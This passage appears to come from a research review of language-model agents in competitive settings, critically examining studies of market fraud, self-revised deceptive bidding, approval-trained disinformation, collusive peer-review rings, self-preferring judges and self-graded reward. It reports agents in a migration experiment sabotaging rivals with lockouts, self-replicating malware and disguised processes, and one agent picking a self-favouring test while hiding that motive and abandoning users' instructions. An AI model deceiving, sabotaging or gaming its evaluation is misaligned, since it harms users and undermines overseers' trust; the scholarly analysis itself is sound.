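In some debates, a judge commented on the proposals after each round. The fair judge assessed them on criteria such as correctness, clarity and novelty, and suggested improvements. It reduced over-competition on all three tasks and restored some of the lost factuality on the open-ended ones. Persuasion still scored 0.71 for over-competition, well above the 0.27 of an ordinary debate.

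The fair judge apparently improved the agents' behaviour, but on search it cut accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10, and from 0.23 to 0.10 in the group of ten. The researchers suggest that its comments made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The four-agent group showed no topic drift, which fits this explanation. If the judge couldn't tell which answer was right, it may also have steered the agents towards a wrong answer that looked careful.

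The biased judge praised some agents and criticised others regardless of what they wrote. Agents in the persuasion debates responded by flattering much more, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. They became less aggressive and incendiary, but o3 and Grok 4 boasted slightly more. This is a sensible response to a judge who cares more about people than proposals. Having agents vote for the worst proposal also reduced over-competition, although their votes became more self-interested in later rounds.

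### Sellers who know the real quality

A debater that boasts about its essay may be sincere, because there is often no fact about how good the essay is, but a seller that advertises a product it knows is poor as good is making a claim it knows is false. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller had $18 a round to spend on production. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and a low-quality one $2. Products advertised as high quality sold for a fixed price of $8, and those advertised as low quality for $3. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a positive or negative rating.

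| Product made | Advertised as | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality | Low quality | −$1 | $9 |

With $18, a seller could make nine poor products and pass them off as good for a profit of $54, or make four good ones and earn $16 honestly. Buyers had so much money that they bought every product on offer, so bad ratings could not deter fraud by driving them away. A purely strategic seller should therefore have lied about everything from the first round.

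With ratings as the only safeguard, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales per run were fraudulent, or about 13%. Together the sellers earned $1,234 per run. They could have earned $5,400 by lying throughout, or $1,600 by making four good products a round and selling them honestly.

Lei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents exploit weak reputation systems without explicit instruction. Nobody ordered the sellers to lie, but their prompt included an instruction to maximise profit, a statement that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made, and a calculation of the profit from selling a poor product as a good one. In Kanchi's experiments, listing a harmful action and stating its effect made agents much more likely to take it. The prompt may therefore account for much of the 13%.

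The claim of strategic exploitation also relies on private interviews. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close, every seller chose to switch to low quality. But in the market itself, the average number of low-quality products stayed between about 10 and 13 a round from round 2 onwards. A real switch by all ten sellers would have produced 90. Other interview questions didn't fit the market. In one, sellers were told that they had many bad reviews because of their past fraud, and in another, they were asked whether they would cut prices, which the rules didn't allow.

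#### Putting money behind a claim

In another version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to an advertisement. A buyer who received a poor product under a warranted claim of high quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect $8 from the seller. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from it, which is less than the $4 from an honest claim when p is above 1/4. Challenging a claim known to be false earns the buyer a net $7, so the threat of a challenge is credible.

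Fraudulent sales fell to 14.0 per run out of about 462, or 3%. Sellers' total profit rose to $1,625, and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Incentives alone can't explain the drop in fraud, because warrants were optional. Since buyers bought everything anyway, a strategic seller could have left the warrant off and kept the full $6. The sellers may have expected buyers to prefer warranted products, or the long passage on honest advertising in the new prompt may have influenced them.

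The researchers also let sellers talk to one another and posted alarming news about rising fees, a price war or a large loan payment due in a week. In the market without warrants, there was less fraud under these conditions than in the main comparison, with 7 to 10 fraudulent sales per run. Sellers in the main comparison couldn't talk, so the news and the conversation may have had opposite effects. Under the price-war message, warrants barely reduced fraudulent sales, from 9.8 to 8.0 per run, although prices were fixed and a price war was impossible.

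### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also exaggerate because of a prompt it wrote itself. In *Evolving Deception*, two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 business scenarios. Each has a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and delivery times, and its only goal is to win. GPT-4o plays both the client, which sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, which reads the private profiles and identifies false claims.

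After a session, an agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions, but the model's parameters don't change. The table shows the results for agents whose original instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood, before → after | Turns containing deception, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
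| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The agents misstated their abilities in at least 84% of sessions before they had revised anything, although the paper presents deception as emerging when agents revise themselves under competition. Revision made the lying somewhat more common, but it increased the success of the bids much more. The agents may have won mainly because they had learned what the client wanted to hear and organised their proposals better.

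More deception didn't reliably win more contracts. Before any revision, telling agents they were allowed to deceive raised the share of deceptive turns for every model, but no model won more than 12% of contracts. In bidding with several rounds of argument, the pairing of Kimi and Qwen won 66% of the time with permission to deceive and 80% without it.

The researchers also steered some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every contract after an honesty-guided revision, and Kimi won 90% after a deception-guided one. However, about 40% of turns after honesty-guided revisions still contained deception. Gemini and Kimi also made more than five distinct false claims per session after these revisions, compared with fewer than four after unguided ones. The researchers interpret the higher count as a sign that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric, but they define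 it as the number of deceptive claims.

The argument that deception transfers better to new situations relies on a small test. Agents revised their instructions in one scenario and then bid in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after deception-guided revision, while Qwen won 67% after honesty-guided revision, a difference of three contracts. The main experiment also allowed only one revision, which is too few to support the claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that honest bidders couldn't displace over time.

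The agents mostly knew they were being deceptive. After unguided or honesty-guided revision, they identified all of the deceptions that the auditor had found in their own bids. Agents steered towards deception came to deny some of theirs, with Gemini recognising 67% of its deceptions and Qwen 70%.

### Training on audience approval

Training could make models keep exaggerating even when the prompt no longer mentions a contest. The business training that Anderson links to Claude's lies in the vending-machine simulation would be an example. El and Zou (2025) tested this effect directly in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences.

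The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all running on GPT-4o-mini with different personas, gave their thoughts and picked the message they preferred. They didn't see the source text, so they had no way to notice an invented detail.

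One training method reinforced the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model wrote before it. The other also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Neither method rewarded dishonesty, and the models had instructions to be truthful. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for each problem.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: trained on choices | Qwen: choices and comments | Llama: before | Llama: trained on choices | Llama: choices and comments |
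|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

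Almost every rate rose, although Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. Llama's 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in a thousand. A company that sends millions of messages would still send many more false ones.

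The paper's summary makes the trade-off look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with that 14.0% rise in deception, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The Llama model with the 6.3-point sales gain misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before, in relative terms. The 22.3% rise in election disinformation came from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. The third pair, a 7.5% gain in engagement and the 188.6% rise, does come from a single model.

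The results for Qwen's sales pitches fit especially poorly with the idea that models exaggerate because exaggeration wins. Training on audience choices raised the pitches' misrepresentation rate by more than half but improved their success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The examples suggest instead that audiences may like specific, vivid messages, and that a small model that learns to be more specific will get more details wrong. One trained model described a phone-style watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78. Training a model on messages picked at random would show how much of the increase comes from pleasing the audience and how much from fine-tuning in general.

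The results also varied with the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personas with demographic profiles (such as age, sex, education and income), misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% and populism in elections by 19%, both in relative terms. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The sales finding is therefore more robust than the disinformation finding.

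In 925 comparisons of Llama's sales pitches, real people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, close to its advantage with the simulated audience. This shows that the training would be commercially useful, which gives companies a reason to do it. Very few of the pitches contained false claims, so the result doesn't show that people preferred them. When the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on election content, the company's system rejected the job. They report no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

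### Selection among agents that don't know they are competing

Selection can occur without a prompt about winning or any change to the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows this with agents that couldn't have been strategising. Each market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same arithmetic question, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

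Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged agents 1 unit for each token they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and got no feedback, and neither they nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the payment rules.

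At the start, agents answered correctly 37% of the time and wrote about 310 tokens. In the market that charges for tokens, such an agent loses 210 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. Only agents that write fewer than 100 tokens can avoid losing money there. In the market that fines mistakes, an agent needs to be right 80% of the time to break even.

| Market | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round |
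|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy fell to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, so prompts that saved tokens also produced mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single original agent. The surviving prompts included phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

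The version with random replacement makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because rewording the prompts might have changed accuracy by itself. Without selection, accuracy seemed to drift upwards, though ten runs were too few to be sure. The token charge therefore lowered accuracy even though rewording, if anything, tended to raise it. The extra tokens in the market with fines are harder to attribute to selection, because the final token count didn't differ significantly from the count under random replacement.

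These agents submitted a number and made no claim about how reliable it was, but their customers paid full price for answers that were usually wrong, much like buyers of falsely advertised products. If customers chose agents by their sales pitches, the same process could spread prompts that happen to produce exaggerated pitches, even if no agent intended to exaggerate. The experiment didn't test this, and it used only one model and one kind of task.

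Many companies already do something similar when they try out several prompts, drop those that perform badly and copy the rest. Most real systems also limit tokens, so the pressure towards short, unchecked answers is realistic wherever customers don't verify the work. When the market penalised mistakes, the same process raised accuracy to 94%, even though no agent was told to be careful.

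## Scoring rivals and oneself

In a debate or a market, an agent has to impress someone else. When competitors grade each other, an agent can also gain by scoring its rivals lower than they deserve. This takes no extra turn and can look like strict grading.

Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, use a simple model to compare underrating with its counterpart, self-promotion. A contestant's chance of winning is its own total score, v, divided by the sum of everyone's scores, T. For small changes:

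gain from adding a point to one's own score ≈ (T − v)/T²

gain from taking a point off one rival ≈ v/T²

With ten equal contestants, T is 10v, so adding a point to one's own score helps nine times as much as taking a point off one rival's. But taking a point off all nine rivals' scores helps about as much as adding one to one's own. Strong rivals' scores can also be lowered further, while weak contestants have more room to raise their own. The model therefore predicts that most contestants will promote themselves and that the strongest will underrate one another.

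### Designers who rate their competitors

Riedl and colleagues tested these predictions with data from Threadless, a company that runs weekly T-shirt design contests. Members anonymously rate designs from 0 to 5 stars, and the company usually picks several winners from the top-rated ones. The data cover 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers over ten years.

Designers often rate in weeks when they haven't entered a design, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings with and without a stake in the contest. They could also compare how competitors and non-competitors rated the same design, which controls for the design's quality.

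On average, designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give a rival zero stars when they were competing. But the estimated effect varies greatly with skill, measured by the average rating of a designer's past work. For two designers of average skill, about 2.3 stars, competing makes almost no difference. If both average 3.5 stars, it raises the chance of a zero by nearly 4 percentage points. Few designers were that good, so that estimate is less certain.

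In 2005, Threadless doubled its prize from $500 to $1,000 without advance notice. Competitors were 3.7 percentage points less likely than non-competitors to give a design zero stars in the six months before the change, but only 1.5 points less likely in the six months after. Their zero-star ratings of rivals thus rose by 2.2 points relative to non-competitors' ratings, even though the designs had improved. The larger prize made competitors harsher, but mostly by reducing their leniency, since on average they still gave fewer zeros than non-competitors.

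Self-promotion was far more common. About three-quarters of designers rated their own entries, and 97% of those ratings were five stars. The average rating from other people was 1.8.

Designers might sincerely have thought their work deserved five stars. To test this, the researchers looked at another rule change, after which Threadless removed designs that averaged less than 1.5 stars once 100 people had voted. Designers then began to rate themselves earlier, typically 25% of the way through the sequence of votes instead of 43%. This suggests that they were timing their votes to keep their designs in the contest, although someone who honestly loved their own design would also have had a reason to vote early.

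Strategic raters mostly combined promoting themselves with underrating rivals, according to Riedl and colleagues. Designers who promoted themselves were 3.1 points more likely to give rivals zero stars than designers who didn't. But when the researchers compared the same person across contests, self-promotion went with a 0.2-point lower rate of zeros. Competitive people apparently tend to do both, but there is little sign that they underrate rivals more in the contests where they promote themselves.

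Underrating rivals changed the results more than self-promotion did. Removing the estimated underrating would have changed the top-ranked design in 12% of contests. Removing the extra stars agents gave themselves would have changed it in only 1.4%, because nearly all agents promoted themselves and the extra stars largely cancelled out.

### Reviewers with papers in the same conference

The peer-review simulation by Li and colleagues gives language-model agents the same conflict of interest. The researchers ran 90 conferences, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in some and Qwen3.7-Flash in others. Each conference had 50 agents and lasted ten rounds. A reviewer received each paper's honest score and, in most versions, could underrate a rival's paper. There was a 1% chance that an audit would catch a dishonest score and bar the reviewer from submitting papers for two rounds.

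In some conferences, ten of the agents were split into two rings of five. The prompt told them they were in an informal alliance and, in the main version, that they should maximise the ring's acceptances. Ring members could also give each other's papers the top score. The table shows how often reviewers underrated rivals when they could.

| Model | Limit on submissions | Conferences without rings | Reviewers outside rings | Ring members |
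|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Same for everyone | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | Rises with an author's past scores | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Qwen | Same for everyone | 14% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen | Rises with an author's past scores | 10% | 11% | 32% |

Most reviewers without allies reported the honest score, although a lower one would have been very hard to detect. Rings didn't make the other reviewers harsher. The simulation supplied the honest score, so agents didn't have to judge the papers, and a preference for a certain style of work can't explain the low scores. However, the prompt listed underrating as an allowed option, and agents might have done it less if they had needed to think of it themselves.

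#### Why a ring makes underrating pay

A reviewer acting alone gains little from underrating a paper because it can't choose which paper benefits. If the low score pushes an accepted paper below the cutoff, a rejected paper takes its place. Li and colleagues assume that each rejected paper in contention is equally likely to be accepted instead, so a reviewer with q of the Q papers in contention gains q/Q acceptances on average. In a ring of k agents with q such papers each, every member counts the whole ring's acceptances as its own, so its average gain is kq/Q.

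Suppose 100 papers are in contention and each agent has two of them. A successful low score is worth 0.02 acceptances to a lone reviewer and 0.10 to a member of a ring of five. If the low score succeeds one time in four, the expected gains fall to 0.005 and 0.025.

The ring member and the lone reviewer face the same audit risk. An agent that submits three papers a round and gets 27% of them accepted would lose about 1.6 acceptances during a two-round suspension. With a 1% chance of an audit, the expected loss is about 0.016 acceptances. The ring member therefore benefits on balance from underrating a rival's paper, while the lone reviewer benefits only when the paper is especially close to the cutoff.

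This advantage should disappear when ring members' goal counts only their own papers, but 44% of the gap between members and other reviewers remained for DeepSeek (36% to 58% across repeated runs) and 71% remained for Qwen (49% to 90%).

Li and colleagues interpret the remainder as in-group bias, which earlier studies had also found in language models. Even with the new goal of getting their own papers accepted, members gave their allies' papers the top score in about 95% of cases. They still knew about the alliance and could expect favours in return, so they may also have kept cooperating for practical reasons. Preventing ring members from reviewing each other's papers would remove that exchange of favours and leave any bias against outsiders in place.

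#### When scores limit future submissions

The researchers also ran conferences with their numerical agents, which maximise expected acceptances. When every author could submit three papers a round, these agents underrated rivals 10% of the time. When the limit ranged from one to five papers and rose with an author's average past score, they underrated rivals 61% of the time.

The likely reason is that under the score-based limit, a low score can reduce the number of papers a rival submits later, which leaves less competition even when the score doesn't change the decision on the current paper. Under a fixed limit, lowering an 8 to a 5 achieves nothing unless it changes that decision. Compared with an honest conference, underrating reduced the total true value of accepted papers by 1.5% under the fixed limit and 13.5% under the score-based one.

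The language-model agents reacted much less. The score-based limit raised underrating from 12% to 20% among DeepSeek agents without rings, and lowered it from 14% to 10% among Qwen agents. The agents knew the rule, but they had to work out for themselves that a low score could weaken a rival in later rounds. Kanchi's agents similarly failed to use profitable actions against a rival when nobody pointed out those actions.

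Restricting who may review can also give established authors a way to hold back newcomers. In another version with numerical agents, only authors with accepted papers could review. When everyone scored honestly, agents who started with the right to review averaged 0.285 acceptances per round, almost the same as the 0.282 for the rest. With underrating, they averaged 0.316 and the others 0.287.

#### Fabrication by the two model families

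An agent's honesty about its own work seems to have been a poor guide to how it would treat rivals. Authors could fabricate results to make their papers look stronger, and fabricated papers made up between 0.2% and 0.7% of DeepSeek submissions and between 51% and 56% of Qwen submissions. Yet DeepSeek ring members underrated outsiders more than twice as often as Qwen ring members did.

Some of Qwen's fabrication may have been careless. For each idea, the prompt showed authors the forecast score and chance of acceptance of every version within their budget, and a fabricated paper looked stronger. The prompt also included the chance of detection and the two-round ban, but an agent that just picked the most promising forecast could have overlooked these. Qwen authors also asked for more than their budget or submission limit allowed in at least half of their decisions, so they weren't following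 the rules closely.

The damage from underrating wasn't obvious in the overall results, either. In DeepSeek conferences with a fixed limit and no rings, the total true value of accepted papers was about 8% higher when reviewers could underrate rivals than when they had to be honest. Authors chose to submit nothing 7% of the time when underrating was possible, compared with 13% when honesty was required. The extra submissions may have outweighed the harm from inaccurate scores.

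### Self-scores and peer scores

A model may also score its own work too highly when it has nothing to gain. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS* (2026), Margalit, Avram and colleagues had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score every answer from 1 to 10. In the main version, the judges saw the answers in random order and without the models' names. Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did, although for several the difference was close to zero or negative.

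Peer scores also correlated more strongly with accuracy than self-scores did (0.90 versus 0.54) on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The researchers therefore left self-scores out of their ranking.

A gap between self-scores and peer scores doesn't prove favouritism, because some judges are lenient with everyone. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average of 9, while its peers give them 8. If it also scores other models' answers a point higher than the other judges do, it isn't favouring itself. Judges in this experiment differed considerably in severity, and Margalit and colleagues say that their measure can't separate severity from a preference for one's own work.

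#### Recognising one's own work

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these effects by having models judge lists instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 lists of 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, chosen from a pool of 200. Every model then scored all 300 lists on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Because the ingredients were already written, a model's writing style couldn't reveal that it had made a list.

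Seven of the ten models gave their own lists a higher average score. Much of this was deserved, because other judges also gave high scores to the lists of models that chose well. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's lists and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The models' remaining preference for their own lists was 0.003 points, effectively zero, compared with 0.18 when those two judges were included.

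The researchers then labelled lists as either the judge's own or the work of "another language model", using lists that the judge had rated about equally in the blind test. Lists labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges favoured the lists labelled as their own. An agent might therefore mark down work that it knows is a competitor's, even without a prize.

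Other research also suggests that apparent self-preference has several sources. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that strong models favoured their own answers more, but often because those answers were objectively better. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly on problems that the judge had trouble solving. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected earlier results by comparing judges' verdicts on their own answers with their verdicts on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier research remained statistically significant after the correction.

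*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persisted in some comparisons between equally familiar outputs, and was much stronger when a judge recognised the output as its own. Hiding names may therefore not be enough to prevent self-preference in a contest where models grade ordinary text.

#### When the score is the reward

Incentives can lead a model to inflate its own scores even if it has no general preference for its own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) studies an extreme case, in which a model writes an answer, grades it from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. The model maximises its reward by always giving itself a 1, whatever the quality of the answer. The researchers observed grade inflation in their experiments, as this reasoning predicts.

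An experimenter could find out how much of a biased score comes from the incentive by having the same judge score the same work with and without a stake in the result. Riedl and colleagues came close to this with human designers. Chae and colleagues gave their models nothing to win, so they measured bias without an incentive. Reviewers in the peer-review simulation always had papers of their own at stake, so there is no baseline for how often they would underrate work without competition.

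Leaving out self-scores doesn't remove the incentive to mark rivals down. In a group of 12 models, each model gets scores from 11 others, so a judge that takes one point off every answer by a rival lowers that rival's average by 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09, which could decide a close contest. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but their models weren't trying to win the ranking, so the experiment can't show how often models would exploit it.

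### Credit and blame

Agents that work together also judge each other when they explain a success or failure. If their rewards depend on how much each seems to have contributed, claiming credit and avoiding blame have the same effect as inflating one's own score.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a task for two partners. Each partner chose one of nine locations, where larger rewards came with a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result equally. Each partner then rated their own share of the credit for a success or the blame for an attack, on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that made some cautious and others bold.

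On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit than blame, and agents claimed 0.031 more. The difference depended on whether a partner had chosen a safer or riskier location than the other partner.

| Own choice, compared with the partner's | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Same | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
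| Riskier | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

People who had made the safer choice took nearly half the credit for a success but less than a third of the blame for an attack. They had some justification, because the other person had put them in more danger. Agents in the same position took equal shares of each. But agents that had made the riskier choice were more self-serving than people who had done the same, because they claimed as much credit and accepted less blame.

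The even split may have been a default answer rather than a sign of fairness. Agents chose the middle of the scale in 74% of rounds. They also gained nothing by claiming credit, because their reward was already fixed.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, found much more blame-shifting when models had to choose a single cause. Actor-observer asymmetry is the human tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures but to blame other people for theirs. For example, an agent whose program times out might blame the server, while a reviewer might blame the code.

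The researchers wrote records of failures that could plausibly be blamed on either the agent or something else. They showed each record to a model twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside observer, and asked which was at fault. They tested six models on 100 records of failures between two agents. In 23% to 31% of cases, the models blamed outside causes when they were in the agent's role but blamed the agent when they were the observer.

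Some of these changes could have been random. A model that answered inconsistently would also sometimes blame itself as the actor and outside causes as the observer, which happened in 3% to 10% of cases. Subtracting this rate leaves a difference of 13 to 26 percentage points, so random inconsistency explains only part of the result.

Models often blamed a human user less readily than another agent. In another 100 records, the possible causes were the agent's work and the user's instructions. GPT-5.1 held the agent responsible from both points of view in 94% of these records, compared with 42% when the other party was an agent. The self-serving reversal occurred in 5% of cases with a user and 23% with another agent. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the reversal rate was 29% in both settings.

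The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Llama could divide responsibility equally, whereas the models in the second experiment had to pick one side. Those models also read about failures they hadn't caused, so the role they were given was enough to change their verdict. Neither experiment rewarded agents for avoiding blame.

Li, Wu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to state the explanation that suited its role, argue against it, and then use the evidence to decide on a cause. In tests on failures with a known cause, the model shifted blame in the self-serving direction in 5.4% of cases on financial questions. Three larger models without this training did so in 13.5% to 24.8% of cases after being told to take a defensive or a critical role. On database queries, the trained model's rate was 10.2%, only slightly lower than the 10.4% for the best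 model without the training.

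## Self-favouring settlements and secret alliances

Competing agents can also agree on how to end a dispute, what price to charge or whom to protect. The agent that proposes the terms can make them favour itself, and the agreement can harm somebody who had no say in it. Such agreements nearly always have an ordinary reason too, because ending a dispute or working with a partner is usually sensible.

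### A fight over one program

In Anthropic's migration experiment, three copies of one model had to move the same Python program to three different languages. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the program ran on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

All the models sabotaged their rivals. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with lockouts, self-replicating malware and scripts that killed competing programs. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report that it was the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it running.

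These results are the main evidence against a general claim that agents rarely sabotage each other. Sabotage was routine here but rare in the Energy Society, partly because only this setting rewarded an agent directly for removing a rival.

Incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Kanchi's agents also had a profitable way to interfere, but they never used it unless the prompt listed it. They could work on their own release and ignore the rival's. In the migration, an agent that investigated why its program had stopped would probably come across a rival's program, and killing that program would look like a repair.

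The experiment doesn't show how often agents would sabotage each other in other settings. Anthropic gave them incompatible orders and a machine on which they could lock each other out, and agents in a milder setting might have no reason to sabotage each other. The agents also believed they were under attack, so some of the sabotage may have been retaliation.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. A conflict ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one gave up, and by truce when all three agreed on a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

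Agents sometimes behaved badly before reaching a truce. In some Mythos episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Agents that reached a truce often left written apologies. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, while it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

Anthropic suspects that agents settle when they consider what the others are trying to do, and that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to do so. It may also matter that all three agents were copies of the same model, since copies tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 such agents at once on another project, 18 of them gave a branch of the code the same name. If one copy is ready to settle, the other two probably are as well. A Mythos 5 agent facing two rivals running on Opus 4.6 might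 find it much harder to reach a truce.

### A contest that favoured Rust

Several Mythos 5 episodes ended with the performance contest between the languages, and the Rust agent's private reasoning shows how such a contest came about. The agent first thought that everyone should agree on an objective, verifiable criterion, and predicted that Rust would probably win. It called this "self-serving but genuinely principled" and considered it the best honest way to get its version accepted.

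While the agent looked for a measure that would favour Rust without seeming to, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", that is, choosing a measure because of who will win on it. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program and their users' instructions.

There is a good case that this settlement was fair. Speed is a good reason to prefer one version of a server program, and anyone can check the result of a speed test. The rivals were copies of the same model, so they presumably also knew that Rust is fast, but they still agreed to the contest. It ended a conflict that was damaging everyone's work. Almost any test would have favoured one of the agents, and it is a lot to expect an agent to propose a test it thinks it will lose.

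But whoever chooses the test largely chooses the winner. Suppose the three versions ranked as follows on three reasonable tests. (The rankings are invented.)

| Test | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Time needed to build a new version | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Number of the owner's engineers who know the language | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Each agent could honestly defend the test that it would win. The remark about metric shopping is the most incriminating detail because it suggests that the Rust agent expected the others to object if they knew how it had chosen the measure. The users hadn't agreed to the contest. The Go agent gave up its user's migration without the user's consent, which a lawyer would need from a client before settling a case.

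The losers' agreement is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Say that getting its own version accepted is worth 1 to an agent. If the fight continues, each agent has a one-in-three chance of winning but loses d through damage and wasted effort. If Rust has a 90% chance of winning the contest and the others have 5% each, the contest is worth 0.05 to the Go agent. It should accept if

0.05 > 1/3 − d, which means d > 0.28

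Even a heavily slanted contest is therefore worth accepting if the fight is damaging enough. Drawing lots would also end the fight and give everyone a one-in-three chance. The Rust agent gets a performance contest instead, which raises its chance by 57 percentage points and lowers the others' combined chance by the same amount.

Researchers could separate the two readings by having the same model choose a test before telling it which language it will work in. If it still chose speed, something other than its own advantage would explain the choice. They could also compare the three agents' proposals. If Go agents tended to propose build time and TypeScript agents familiarity, self-interest would be the likely cause, since copies of one model should otherwise have the same preferences.

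It would also help to tell the rivals how the Rust agent chose its measure and see whether they still agreed. A contest rigged so that Rust lost would show whether the Rust agent accepted defeat. The reasoning Anthropic quotes comes from the agent whose language the most obvious test happened to favour, so it can't settle the question.

### How people judge what is fair

People also tend to see the arrangement that suits them as the fair one. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which this bias caused negotiations to fail, and traces it to people evaluating information selectively. It also reports the bias among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where it affected strikes.

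Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe an example from earlier research. One person had worked 7 hours and received $25, and another had worked 10 hours. Participants in the role of the person who worked 10 hours thought they deserved $35.24 on average. When somebody else had worked the 10 hours, participants thought $30.29 was fair. Equal hourly pay would come to about $35.70 and equal total pay to $25, so people could find a reasonable principle to support a higher or lower figure, much as the Rust agent did.

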